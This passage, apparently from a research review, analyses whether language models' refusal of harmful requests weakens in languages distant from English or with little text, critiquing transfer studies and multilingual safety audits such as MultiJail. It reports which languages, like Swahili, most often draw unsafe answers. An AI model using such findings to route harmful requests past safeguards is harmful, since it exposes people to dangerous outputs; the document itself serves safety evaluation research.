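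| Task | Similarity in syntax | Similarity in family | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.92, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.68 | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Tagging | 0.90, 0.68 | 0.82, 0.58 | 0.47, 0.54 |
| Entity recognition | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.42, 0.37 |
| Inference | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.77, 0.70 |
| Question answering | 0.84, 0.69 | 0.79, 0.81 | 0.89, 0.81 |

Lauscher and colleagues conclude that structural similarity determines transfer on the form tasks, while the amount of text is crucial for the meaning tasks. The table supports the claim about text, which correlates more strongly with transfer on the two meaning tasks (0.79 on average) than on the three form tasks (0.54). But syntactic similarity correlates with transfer at least as strongly on the meaning tasks (0.82) as on the form tasks (0.73), and on inference its correlation is stronger than that of the amount of text in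 both models. So distance from English may still matter for refusal, even if refusal is a task about meaning.

These correlations are imprecise. With 14 languages, the 95% confidence interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.66 to 0.96, and the one around 0.70 runs from 0.27 to 0.90. The tasks also used different languages. Inference included Swahili and Urdu, which have little text, and a wider range of text volumes tends to produce a higher correlation. That can't be the whole explanation, since question answering included neither language. The published results also probably contain a copying error, since they give Hindi and Hebrew exactly the same loss on all three form tasks in both models.

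Languages closer to English also tend to have more text, so Lauscher and colleagues tried to separate the two with a regression that selected the best combination of predictors for each task. For inference in XLM-R, it gave nearly equal weight to syntax (0.51) and the amount of text (0.49). For question answering, it gave almost all the weight to the amount of text in Multilingual BERT and to similarity of sound patterns in XLM-R. Sound patterns can hardly affect how a model reads written text, so their similarity was probably a proxy for another factor. This is common when a regression selects from six correlated predictors using data on eleven languages.

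Comparing the two models gets around some of this. XLM-R was trained on much more text than Multilingual BERT in most of the languages, but the languages' distances from English are the same for both models. If the amount of text drives transfer, XLM-R should do better, and if distance does, the two should score about the same. Average scores in the other languages changed as follows.

| Task | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
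|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 53% | 49% |
| Tagging | 67% | 66% |
| Entity recognition | 79% | 85% |
| Inference | 66% | 73% |
| Question answering | 46% | 54% |

Scores in English changed by less than two points on every task. In the other languages, scores on both meaning tasks improved by seven or eight points, and inference improved in all 14, while parsing and tagging did not improve. The models also differ in other ways, such as how they split words into tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text volume. It is still better evidence than the correlations that text volume helps with meaning tasks.

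Swahili fits this too. It has the same word order and script as English, but it had the largest loss on inference of all 14 languages in both models. XLM-R scored 20 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 11 points lower in Chinese, which is also unrelated to English but has much more text than Swahili.

The 2026 comprehension test by da Silva and Eicher supports the same conclusion, but it measured how well current models understand a language rather than how well a skill learned in English transfers to it.

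### No single distance works for every task

A second line of research is about predicting which source language will work best for a given target. *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (2019) introduced LangRank, the ranking program described earlier, and tested it on translation, entity linking, tagging and parsing. After being trained on past results, LangRank chose better source languages than any of the simple rules it was compared with.

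More recent studies explain why simple rules fail. Blaschke and colleagues examined transfer among 263 languages in tagging, parsing and topic classification, and found that the effect of similarity depends on the task, how the model represents text, and how similarity is defined. Studies also disagree about which measures predict transfer worst. *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) reports that every URIEL distance correlates with transfer, but that the two sound-based distances correlate more weakly than the others. Lauscher and colleagues found that similarity of sound patterns was among the best predictors on every task except inference.

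Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), some of whom designed the recalibrated distances, ran the largest recent comparison in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They used ten tasks and two models, XLM-R and mT5, and scored each method by the share of performance lost, as in the earlier tests of the recalibrated distances. They also tested a rule of always using English, which is close to how refusal training works.

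English was the best choice in three cases, all of them meaning tasks: topic classification on one dataset with XLM-R, and inference and question answering with mT5. It did worse on the form tasks. With XLM-R, it lost 25% on tagging and 36% on parsing, while the best method lost 15% and 24%. These results fit the contrast between form and meaning, but the results on Taxi1500, another topic-classification dataset, don't. There, English lost 45% with XLM-R, while the best method lost 10%. Of the 762 target languages in Taxi1500, 95% are low-resource, compared with 74% in the other topic-classification dataset. English can therefore be the best choice on one dataset and a poor choice on another for the same task, perhaps because the datasets include different languages.

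Differences between tasks accounted for 41% of the variation in losses for English with XLM-R and 66% with mT5. The share was between 40% and 56% for most single distances, and between 10% and 25% for the average of six distances. Safety researchers who pick one URIEL distance because it predicted tagging well therefore have little reason to expect it to predict refusal too. The six-distance average is a safer choice, though Ng and colleagues didn't test it on anything like refusal.

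The loss from using English instead of the best source, as a share of the best source's score, was also much larger for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones, by 20 points with XLM-R and 32 points with mT5. Choosing the source by a single distance measure gave similar gaps. The absolute loss was similar for both groups, so the gaps are partly due to the best source's lower scores in low-resource languages, which make the same loss a larger share.

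*Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) ranks source languages by how similarly the model represents them and the target language, rather than by distance, on the grounds that even a close source is useless if the model can't process it. When Ng and colleagues tested this method, it did about as well as averaged distances overall but worse on low-resource languages.

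The narrow range of languages limits many of these studies. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) covers only part-of-speech tagging in 20 target languages, 13 of them Indo-European, and cautions that its findings may not generalise. *MasakhaPOS* (2023), a study of tagging in African languages, cites de Vries and colleagues (2022) for the point that English may be a poor source language for transfer to distant languages, especially in tagging.

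Ng and colleagues ran their tests recently, but on XLM-R and mT5, which date from 2020 and 2021. They left newer models of the kind behind chatbots to future work, so even their results may not apply to models in use today.

### Models that learned separately

Each of these studies used a model trained on many languages together, with unequal amounts of text per language. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, avoided both problems by using nine small models of the same design, each trained on about a gigabyte of text in a single language: English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese or Japanese.

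Researchers gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation and compared the internal activations using centred kernel alignment. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. It averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched. The English and German pair scored 0.82, and the Chinese and Arabic pair scored 0.64.

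Zhou and colleagues then correlated the scores for the 36 pairs with URIEL distances and with a measure of how well the two models had learned their languages (the average error in predicting text).

| Predictor | Correlation with similarity |
|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | −0.60 |
| Genetic distance | −0.45 |
| Prediction error | −0.44 |
| Geographic distance | −0.39 |
| Distance in sound inventory | −0.21 (not significant) |

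In a regression, prediction error alone explained about 19% of the variation in similarity, and adding syntactic distance doubled that. This is some of the best evidence that distance matters in itself, because the researchers held the amount of text constant by design instead of adjusting for it afterwards.

This evidence is weaker than the p-values make it look. As in Rahbar's study, the pairs are not independent, because all 36 come from only nine languages. Six of the nine are Indo-European. The URIEL distances are also correlated with one another, and Zhou and colleagues did not try to separate them, so the stronger correlation for grammar (−0.60) than for ancestry (−0.45) doesn't show that grammar matters more. In a looser comparison of five larger models from different research groups, the English model was slightly more similar to the Chinese one (0.70) than to the Polish one (0.67),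 although Polish is related to English.

The study also found that similarity rose at each step as the amount of training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, although the two larger amounts were used with a larger model. Zhou and colleagues then paired the English model with Swahili, Tagalog, Uzbek and Amharic models trained on as much text as the others. The gap between translated and shuffled sentences was 0.39 to 0.58, compared with 0.59 for Chinese and 0.62 for French. They describe this as the same range, and although it is a little lower, the difference is small for languages that normally have so much less text.

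To test whether the similarity had practical use, researchers found a single rotation that lined up one model's activations with another's. When they inserted the English model's rotated activations for a country into the German model, the German model became more likely to name that country's capital in 85% of cases. Random activations had this effect about half the time, and the German model's own activations had it 98% of the time.

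So two models can end up with similar representations even if neither learned from the other's language. If refusal depends on these shared representations, English safety training could transfer to distant languages, but less well as syntactic distance grows. However, Zhou and colleagues measured similarity between representations in models that had not learned to refuse, and apart from the test with capitals, they did not study whether skills transfer.

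### Which kind of task refusal resembles

To refuse reliably, a model has to understand a request and recognise when it is harmful, which looks more like inference or topic classification than tagging. If so, the studies above suggest that refusal will transfer less well to languages with little text, with some effect from syntactic distance from English. They also suggest that more text in a language will improve transfer, even though its distance from English stays the same.

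Refusal may still depend partly on form. Models that react to alarming words, like those Kim and Kim trained on stock apologies, have learned something closer to entity recognition. Scrambling the word order did far more damage on that task.

Lauscher and colleagues also gave models trained in English a few labelled examples in the target language. Ten sentences improved parsing by 14 to 17 points on average, but even 1,000 examples improved natural language inference by only 2 to 3 points. This suggests a way to test whether refusal is mainly about form or meaning. If it is mainly about form, a few refusals in Swahili should close much of the gap with English. Otherwise they should do little, and more Swahili text should help more.

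The comparison with ordinary tasks could fail for several reasons, most seriously because misunderstanding always lowers the score on an ordinary task but can make a model look safer on harmful requests. Distance from English could therefore reduce accuracy on every ordinary task and have no effect on unsafe answers, or even reduce them.

For a model to give an unsafe answer in a language, its instruction-following training also has to transfer to that language while its refusal training does not. Studies of tagging or inference measure the transfer of one skill at a time, so they can't predict this difference. Even two kinds of safety training can transfer differently, as detoxification and refusal training do.

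Researchers also controlled the ordinary-task experiments in ways that aren't possible with commercial models. They knew how much text in each language the model was trained on, and they knew that its training included no labelled examples in the target language. Outside researchers who study refusal seldom know either.

Finally, besides distance and data volume, the similarity between test and training text can affect performance on ordinary tasks. Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, analysed scores from other researchers' earlier study of a model trained to translate from English into five South Asian languages. This similarity was the best predictor of translation quality. After training on 25,000 sentence pairs from news, the model scored 35.5 on Hindi news and 3.5 on the Hindi Bible. Doubling the training data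 made almost no difference to either score. The five languages are all at a similar distance from English, so the study could not have found much effect of distance.

Refusal may have the same weakness. English safety data mostly covers harms that people describe in English, so a Yoruba request about a local scam differs from that data in subject as well as language. Translating English requests into Yoruba keeps the subject the same, which helps isolate the effect of language. But it may also make refusal look more reliable than it is for requests that Yoruba speakers would write themselves.

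## Safety audits that test distance, language family and word order

Safety audits measure refusal directly by comparing unsafe response rates across languages in finished models, whereas results on ordinary tasks are only indirect evidence. Most audits show only that models are safer in English than in some other languages, but three recent ones also test whether a feature of the language predicts the unsafe response rate. In one, language family predicted unsafe answers and word order did not. In another, unsafe answers became slightly rarer with distance from English. The third audit's conclusion was that safety falls as that distance grows. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of models and comparisons.

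### Family and word order in 78 low-resource languages

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* covers the most languages. The company, a division of the translation firm Welocalize, sells multilingual training data and safety testing. Its researchers took harmful, controversial and harmless requests from five public collections and used commercial systems to translate them into 78 low-resource languages. They sent these to ten models and collected about 210,000 answers, roughly 270 per model in each language. An automatic grader marked each answer safe or unsafe. People checked samples of the translations, and the company says the grader agreed closely with human experts.

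Unsafe response rates were up to 25 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages than in English. In a press release, Welo Data gives the example of hate and discrimination, where the rate rose from under 10% in English to 40–50% in several languages. Rates rose by 20 to 25 points for some models, but by fewer than 6 for others because they were already unsafe in English.

The researchers then compared language families. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. (Nilo-Saharan is a proposed family of African languages that includes Luo and Kanuri, and some linguists doubt that its members share an ancestor.)

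Those figures are increases in odds, which are easy to misread as increases in rates. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which a predictor multiplies them. Suppose models give unsafe answers to 20% of requests in low-resource Indo-European languages. The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Raising them by 60% gives 0.40, which is a rate of 0.40/1.40, or 29%. Raising them by 90% gives 0.475, a rate of 32%. So the rate would rise by 9 to 12 points. From a starting rate of 40%, the same odds ratios would give rates of 52% to 56%.

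Word order had no meaningful effect. This fits the family result, since most Niger-Congo languages put the verb before its object, as English does, while many low-resource Indo-European languages in South Asia put the verb last. If word order mattered much, the Indo-European group should have lost some of its advantage.

A Stanford audit of ten languages, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), provides some support for this. It estimated the share of requests that were harder for models to refuse in each language than in English, beyond a general offset for that language. The share was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, which both use English word order. It was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Korean and Bengali, which put the verb last. The audit was not designed to test word order, and nine languages are too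 few to settle whether it matters.

Welo Data's null result may have missed a modest effect of word order, though. It gives no confidence interval and doesn't say whether it tested word order and language family together. Languages in the same family tend to share a word order, so an analysis that includes family can detect an effect of word order only from families whose languages differ in word order. The result also covers only one feature of grammar.

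### What the family effect could be

The family result comes from Welo Data, a vendor that profits when developers worry about multilingual safety, so its presentation of the numbers should be read with caution. The bigger problem is that Welo Data lists the model, the type of harm and the language family as factors in its analysis but mentions no measure of how much text each language has. Testing only low-resource languages doesn't make up for this, because the label covers languages with tens of thousands of Wikipedia articles as well as languages with almost none, and Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages are probably concentrated at the bottom of that range.

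Welo Data draws the same conclusion, writing that the pattern follows "disparities in data availability and model representation across language families". On this reading, language family is mostly a proxy for how much text is available in a language.

Welo Data found relatively small gaps in the Austronesian group, as in the Indo-European one, which supports the company's reading over ancestry. Austronesian languages such as Javanese are at the maximum genetic distance from English, as are Niger-Congo languages such as Yoruba. If that distance drove unsafe answers, the two families should have done equally badly. However, the Austronesian family includes Indonesian and Malay, which have a good deal of text, while no Niger-Congo language has more than Swahili. Models may therefore do better in languages with a well-covered relative. Without data volumes for the 78 languages, there is no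 way to tell this apart from a direct effect of text volume.

Translation errors, which are more common in languages with little text, could also account for part of the gap. Collecting more answers doesn't correct for these errors or for having few languages per family. With 210,000 answers, almost any difference between families will look precise, but the Nilo-Saharan estimate probably depends on only a handful of the 78 languages.

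A later leaderboard from Welo Data compares English with 15 medium-resource and 35 low-resource languages in nine models, and reports that every model was less safe outside English. It can't be used to estimate the size of the gap, because the company picked requests that maximised the difference between English and low-resource languages and favoured the languages with the largest differences. Welo Data also counts Swahili as medium-resource, whereas Zhang and colleagues call it low-resource, so results by resource level are not always comparable between audits.

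### Distance from the aligned language

Only one of the three audits quantifies distance, and it measures it from a language other than English. *Além da Distância Linguística* ("Beyond Linguistic Distance"), a Portuguese-language paper by da Silva and Westphall presented at a Brazilian security conference in 2026, tested eight assistants that developers had specialised for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian. If refusal weakens with distance, it should weaken with distance from whichever language a model is aligned to.

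There were two models for each language. Before the analysis, they labelled one weak (older, or with less documented safety training) and the other strong (newer, or better documented). They machine-translated about 310 harmful requests into thirteen languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Danish, English, Finnish, Italian, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Swedish and Ukrainian. They then translated the answers back into English for an automatic judge, which scored each from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to someone with harmful intent. Any score above 0 counted as unsafe.

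They measured distance using the angular distance from URIEL+, the extended database of language features. To measure how well each model had learned each language, they gave the models a multiple-choice reading test with parallel versions in different languages. The resulting score, SPEC, is the average of two standardised quantities, the model's accuracy in that language and how often its answers matched those it gave in its aligned language.

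Da Silva and Westphall set out three hypotheses before running the analysis. H1 was that the unsafe response rate rises with distance from the aligned language, H2 that it falls as SPEC rises, and H3 that distance remains a stronger and more stable predictor than SPEC when both are in the same regression. They based H1 partly on the 2023 study, described earlier, in which every URIEL distance correlated with transfer on ordinary tasks.

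The regression estimates π, the probability that a given model's answer to a given request in a given language is unsafe:

ln( π / (1 − π) ) = α + δ_M + β₁ z(distance) + β₂ z(SPEC) + u_request + u_language

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. α is a constant, and δ_M accounts for each model's general level of safety. The function z rescales a predictor so that one unit is one standard deviation. The last two terms are random effects, which allow some requests and some languages to produce more unsafe answers than others for reasons the other terms don't capture. Under H1, β₁ is positive, and under H2, β₂ is negative. Raising e to the power of β₁ or β₂ gives the odds ratio.

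All three hypotheses failed. The odds ratio for distance was 0.89 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.93), so unsafe answers became slightly less common as distance increased. If a model gave unsafe answers to 20% of requests, one more standard deviation of distance would lower that to 18%. The odds ratio for SPEC was 3.11, which would raise the rate from 20% to 44%, so models gave more unsafe answers in the languages they read best.

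That interval is narrower than it should be. It is based on 31,778 answers, but on only thirteen languages and four aligned ones. The random effect for language accounts for a language being generally less safe in all models, but not for a particular model being unusually unsafe in a particular language, which is what distance is supposed to predict.

The estimate also depends heavily on the results for each model's own aligned language, which is at distance 0, while all the others lie between 0.25 and 0.60. Based on the published distances, these results make up 8% of the data points but account for about 70% of the variation in distance. The regression therefore mostly compares how a model behaves in its own language with how it behaves in other languages. Five of the eight models were very unsafe in their own language, which lowers the estimate for distance.

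Some of the distances are odd too. Portuguese is listed as nearer to English (0.41) than Swedish is (0.45), although Swedish and English are both Germanic. A measure of structure can reasonably disagree with the family tree, but other values are harder to defend. Portuguese is slightly closer to Bulgarian (0.38) than to Spanish (0.39), and Norwegian is the furthest of all twelve languages from both Portuguese and Italian, further than Arabic or Swahili. Random errors like these would tend to hide a real effect of distance, but they are less likely to produce a consistent effect in the wrong direction, so the negative result has another cause.

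### Where the sign changes

Da Silva and Westphall decided in advance to accept H1 only if the slope had the same sign in both models of each pair. The slopes had opposite signs in the Portuguese, Italian and Bulgarian pairs, and both were negative in the Swedish pair. The table gives unsafe response rates and, in the last column, the rank correlation between distance and unsafe rate across the thirteen languages.

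| Model | Label | Own language | Other languages | Swahili | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B (Portuguese) | weak | 92% | 60% | 9% | −0.53 |
| Sabiá-3 (Portuguese) | strong | 5% | 8% | 36% | 0.52 |
| LLaMAntino-2 (Italian) | weak | 67% | 50% | 3% | −0.72 |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA (Italian) | strong | 8% | 11% | 41% | 0.16 |
| GPT-SW3 (Swedish) | weak | 59% | 24% | 3% | −0.68 |
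| AI Sweden Llama-3 (Swedish) | strong | 73% | 33% | 9% | −0.56 |
| BgGPT-7B (Bulgarian) | weak | 90% | 73% | 13% | −0.36 |
| BgGPT-Gemma-2 (Bulgarian) | strong | 9% | 11% | 18% | 0.42 |

The most striking results are in Swahili, where the four weak models give unsafe answers to only 3% to 13% of requests, although all four are very unsafe in their own language. Three of the four strong models are safe in almost every other language but give unsafe answers to 18% to 41% of requests in Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports something similar in a smaller comparison of two models, whose results in Swahili differed by up to 31 points.

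One explanation is that distance doesn't matter and each model has its own pattern of strengths. The other is that distance does weaken refusal, but less capable models look safe in languages they barely know because they can't write usable harmful answers in them. The scoring method makes the second explanation possible, because irrelevant or useless answers score 0, as refusals do.

For the weak models, the second explanation fits better. GPT-SW3, built for the Scandinavian languages, gave unsafe answers to 73% of requests in English, 59% in Swedish, 52% in Norwegian and 46% in Danish. In Finnish, Russian, Bulgarian, Ukrainian, Arabic and Swahili, the rate was 5% or lower. A model that answers most harmful requests in Swedish probably hasn't learned to refuse them in Ukrainian. It more likely can't write a useful answer in that language. The reading test also supports this explanation.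 In all four weak models, SPEC and the unsafe response rate rose together, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.86.

The refusal figures don't settle which of the two explanations is right. Outside its own language, GPT-SW3 gave unsafe answers to 24% of requests and was recorded as refusing 75%, leaving only about 1% for garbled or irrelevant replies. The other weak models had similar results. Either these models hardly ever misunderstood a request in Arabic or Swahili, or the judge counted confused replies as refusals. The second seems more likely for models of this size, and if so, the recorded refusals can't distinguish between the explanations.

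AI Sweden's model doesn't fit either explanation well. It answered about 70% of harmful requests in Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and English, but only 18% to 30% in Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. It is based on Llama 3, which handles those languages reasonably well, so failure to understand is a weak explanation. Perhaps the later Swedish training weakened refusals that the base model had learned, and the effect spread mainly to nearby languages. Distance would then have affected the loss of refusal rather than its transfer. Da Silva and Westphall treat the Swedish pair as an anomaly and don't attribute it to any one stage of training.

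Only three of the eight models, Sabiá-3, LLaMAntino-3-ANITA and BgGPT-Gemma-2, refuse reliably in their own language, so only they have refusal that could fail to transfer. All three have positive correlations with distance, as H1 predicts, which makes the audit weaker evidence against distance than its headline result suggests. It isn't good evidence for distance either, because the largest correlation is 0.52, and with thirteen languages a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant. In Sabiá-3, the rate also stays between 1% and 11% in every language except Swahili, which leaves little variation for distance to explain.

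A larger model can understand a distant language and still be safer in it than in English. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of commercial models, many of them the same model at different randomness settings. Of these, 22 were least safe in English, including every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek. To check whether Grok only looked safer in other languages because it misread the requests, they classified its replies as genuine or confused. Only 2.2% were confused, and correcting for them changed the unsafe response rate by less than one percentage point. Grok remained 6 to 9 percentage points less safe in English than in any of the low-resource languages.

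Other work suggests that models usually refuse more harmful requests in a language when they understand it better. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.70 between a model's general accuracy in a language and its unsafe response rate there, across ten languages. The weak models showed the opposite pattern. But this correlation pools different models, so part of it may come from better models being both more accurate and safer. Within the strong models that refuse reliably, da Silva and Westphall also found negative correlations between SPEC and unsafe answers, from −0.07 to −0.67.

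The two patterns are compatible if unsafe answers are most common at moderate levels of competence. Models proficient in a language would refuse harmful requests in it, provided they have learned to refuse. Models with moderate competence would process the request but fail to detect the harm, and models with very little competence couldn't give a useful answer. Swahili would then be in the middle range for Sabiá-3 and at the bottom for GPT-SW3. A linear effect of distance can't describe this pattern, and a regression that pools both groups of models would average two opposite slopes.

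### Distance from English, worked by hand

Da Silva and Westphall also tested a ninth model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is aligned to English. They used it as a reference and left it out of the regression. But it is their most relevant model for judging whether distance from English matters, and their published figures are enough to test whether it does.

Rank correlation compares the order of two lists. It ranks the languages by distance from English and by unsafe response rate, gives tied languages the average of the ranks they cover, and squares the difference between each language's two ranks.

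| Language | Distance from English | Unsafe response rate | Rank by distance | Rank by rate | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.37 | 13% | 1 | 9 | 64 |
| Portuguese | 0.41 | 10% | 2 | 7.5 | 30.25 |
| Norwegian | 0.44 | 7% | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Swedish | 0.45 | 7% | 4 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Bulgarian | 0.46 | 20% | 5.5 | 10 | 20.25 |
| Ukrainian | 0.46 | 5% | 5.5 | 1 | 20.25 |
| Spanish | 0.47 | 6% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
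| Finnish | 0.47 | 25% | 7.5 | 11 | 12.25 |
| Italian | 0.48 | 6% | 9 | 2.5 | 42.25 |
| Arabic | 0.49 | 10% | 10 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Russian | 0.50 | 8% | 11 | 6 | 25 |
| Swahili | 0.55 | 39% | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 248. With n languages, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / ( n(n² − 1) )

The rank correlation across all twelve languages is 1 − 1488/1716, or +0.13. Swahili ranks last on both lists, so dropping it leaves the sum of squared rank differences at 248 while n falls to 11. The correlation is then 1 − 1488/1320, or −0.13. Adjusting for the ties changes either figure by only about 0.01.

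Neither value is close to significant, since with twelve languages a rank correlation has to be nearly 0.6 to be significant. An ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes of the differences as well as their order, is even more sensitive to Swahili, at 0.45 with it and −0.08 without it.

Including English, which has a distance of 0 and a rate of 3%, raises the rank correlation from 0.13 to 0.32. The correlations that da Silva and Westphall report for the other models also include the aligned language. For each of the three specialised models that refuse reliably, the correlation with distance from English is within 0.2 of zero when English is left out.

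URIEL+ distance therefore ranks these languages poorly, but they do differ. For the three languages in the earlier forged prescription example, the four models that refuse reliably, including the reference, had unsafe response rates of 6% to 10% in Swedish, 11% to 25% in Finnish and 18% to 41% in Swahili. Finnish is in between, but it should be about equal to Swahili if ancestry determined refusal, and match Swedish if data volume did.

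The Arabic results are evidence against language family as a predictor of how well refusal training transfers. Arabic is unrelated to English, but the four models gave unsafe answers to only 6% to 10% of requests in it, about the same as in Swedish. Finnish is evidence against data volume as a predictor, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because the Finnish translations were the worst. Finnish accounted for 58 of the 148 translations that the quality check flagged and 20 of the 48 that the researchers discarded. The researchers also warn about translation quality in Swahili and Ukrainian. Another model did the final check on flagged translations, with no human calibration.

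The audit can't test the effect of word order because all twelve languages in the table except Arabic normally use subject-verb-object order, as English does. The distances from English also cover a narrow range, from 0.37 to 0.55. A wider sample that included Hindi, Japanese or Turkish might give a different result.

### Indian languages and borrowed European figures

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state most clearly, in *Lost in Translation?*, that safety falls with distance from English. They translated 280 requests into Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Assamese and Kannada, had students fluent in each language correct the translations, and sent them to GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table averages the three models.

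| Language | Family | Refused | Unsafe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| Hindi | Indo-European | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Marathi | Indo-European | 41% | 10% | 49% |
| Assamese | Indo-European | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Gujarati | Indo-European | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Kannada | Dravidian | 21% | 21% | 58% |

Shukla and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that consistency drops as a language gets further from English. The models refused slightly more often in Hindi and Marathi than in English. Gujarati, which is related to English, did about as badly as Kannada, an unrelated language. Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati are close relatives with the same word order, but their unsafe response rates ranged from 6% to 22%, so neither ancestry nor word order can explain the spread.

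Data volume explains part of the pattern, because Hindi has by far the most text of the five languages. It doesn't explain why Gujarati and Kannada did worse than Assamese, which probably has less text than either. Llama-3-8B may be responsible for much of that difference. It gave unsafe answers to over 45% of requests in each of the two languages, which accounts for at least two-thirds of their averages.

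The case for distance rests instead on a comparison with European languages, whose refusal rates come from a different study. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL-72B, with GPT-4o as the judge. For plain-text requests, refusal rates averaged 81% to 86% in French, German and Spanish. Shukla and colleagues compare these with their own rates of 21% to 44% for Indian languages and call the contrast "strong quantitative evidence" that safety fails in distant families.

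The English results show the problem with this comparison. Refusal in English was 83% in the European study and 39% in the Indian one, a 44-point gap that language can't explain. The two teams used different models and judges, and half of the requests in the Indian study came from a collection that the European study didn't use. Shukla and colleagues call the comparison "conceptual" and plan a controlled version, but elsewhere they repeat the conclusion without that qualification.

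They also left out three of the European study's seven languages. Averaged over the study's three models, plain-text refusal rates were 82% in Czech, 76% in Slovenian and 83% in Valencian, a variety of Catalan, and unsafe response rates were between 2% and 5%. Less text exists in these languages than in French or German, and Czech and Slovenian are Slavic, so they are more distantly related to English. If distance or scarcity of text had a large effect among European languages, it should have shown up here. However, Derner and Batistič tested only Indo-European languages written in the Latin script.

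A second argument in *Lost in Translation?* concerns the share of replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, such as evasive answers and misunderstandings. One model answered a harmful request in Kannada with facts about the Kannada language. Shukla and colleagues say that this grey area is much larger in Indian languages than in English and take it as a sign of a breakdown across languages. But by their figures it is 56% in English, the same as in Gujarati and larger than in Hindi or Marathi. The misunderstandings are real, but the size of the grey area doesn't separate English from the Indian languages as they claim.

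Finally, Shukla and colleagues infer that safety training depends on English sentence structure and fails when translation changes it. Their evidence is that unsafe answers rose more steeply for requests with deliberately adversarial wording than for requests set in realistic situations. But the two collections of requests also differ in subject, length and how directly they ask for harm, and nobody varied sentence structure on its own. Welo Data tested word order more directly, and its null result is evidence against the inference, despite the gaps in that test.

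### Vocabulary has not had its own test

No published audit seems to have tested lexical similarity on its own. Da Silva and Westphall came closest by counting the word pieces each model needed for the same request in different languages. GPT-SW3 needed more than three times as many for Russian or Arabic as for Swedish. The odds ratio for distance stayed below 1 after they controlled for this count. But the count measures how badly a model's vocabulary fits a language, and two languages can be cut into equally many pieces without sharing any. In GPT-SW3, Spanish and Swahili requests both took 1.7 to 1.8 times as many pieces as Swedish ones, but the unsafe response rate was 35% in Spanish and 3% in Swahili.

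The missing test matters for the family effect because vocabulary and language family overlap closely. An audit of 78 languages could separate their effects only about as precisely as an audit of 19 languages in which the two were unrelated. Welo Data's result could therefore be partly an effect of vocabulary, and there is no way to tell from its design.

Creole languages would help test whether refusal depends on recognising words. Tok Pisin, spoken in Papua New Guinea, takes most of its words from English but has its own grammar and little text. If refusal does depend on recognising words, models should refuse more reliably in Tok Pisin than in a language unrelated to English with about as much text. They would also understand Tok Pisin better because they would recognise many of its words, so the audit would have to test comprehension with harmless questions in both languages before comparing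 refusals.

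## Related and unrelated languages at the same resource level

Most multilingual safety benchmarks group languages into tiers by how much text is available and report unsafe response rates for each tier. A tier often includes both relatives of English and unrelated languages, so comparing languages within it is a rough test of distance that holds data volume roughly constant. In the benchmarks that allow this comparison, models gave unsafe responses about as often in relatives of English as in unrelated languages in the same tier, while the gaps between tiers were often large.

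### MultiJail

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English that native speakers translated into nine other languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use for training. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of it, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. These bands are wide enough that one medium-resource language can have ten times as much text as another.

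They sent the requests to the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 then classified an English translation of each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or off topic).

Unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The average rate rose from 4.3% to 14.9% for ChatGPT and from 3.6% to 10.2% for GPT-4. But Bengali alone accounts for 89 of ChatGPT's 141 unsafe answers in low-resource languages. In Swahili and Javanese, the other two low-resource languages, ChatGPT's rate averaged 8.3%, close to its 7.9% in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Bengali is the only one of the three low-resource languages that is related to English.

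### The matched comparison

A second benchmark covers newer models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* tests six models in ten languages on requests from HarmBench (200 requests) and AdvBench (520). It also includes disguised requests, but only the plain ones measure ordinary refusal.

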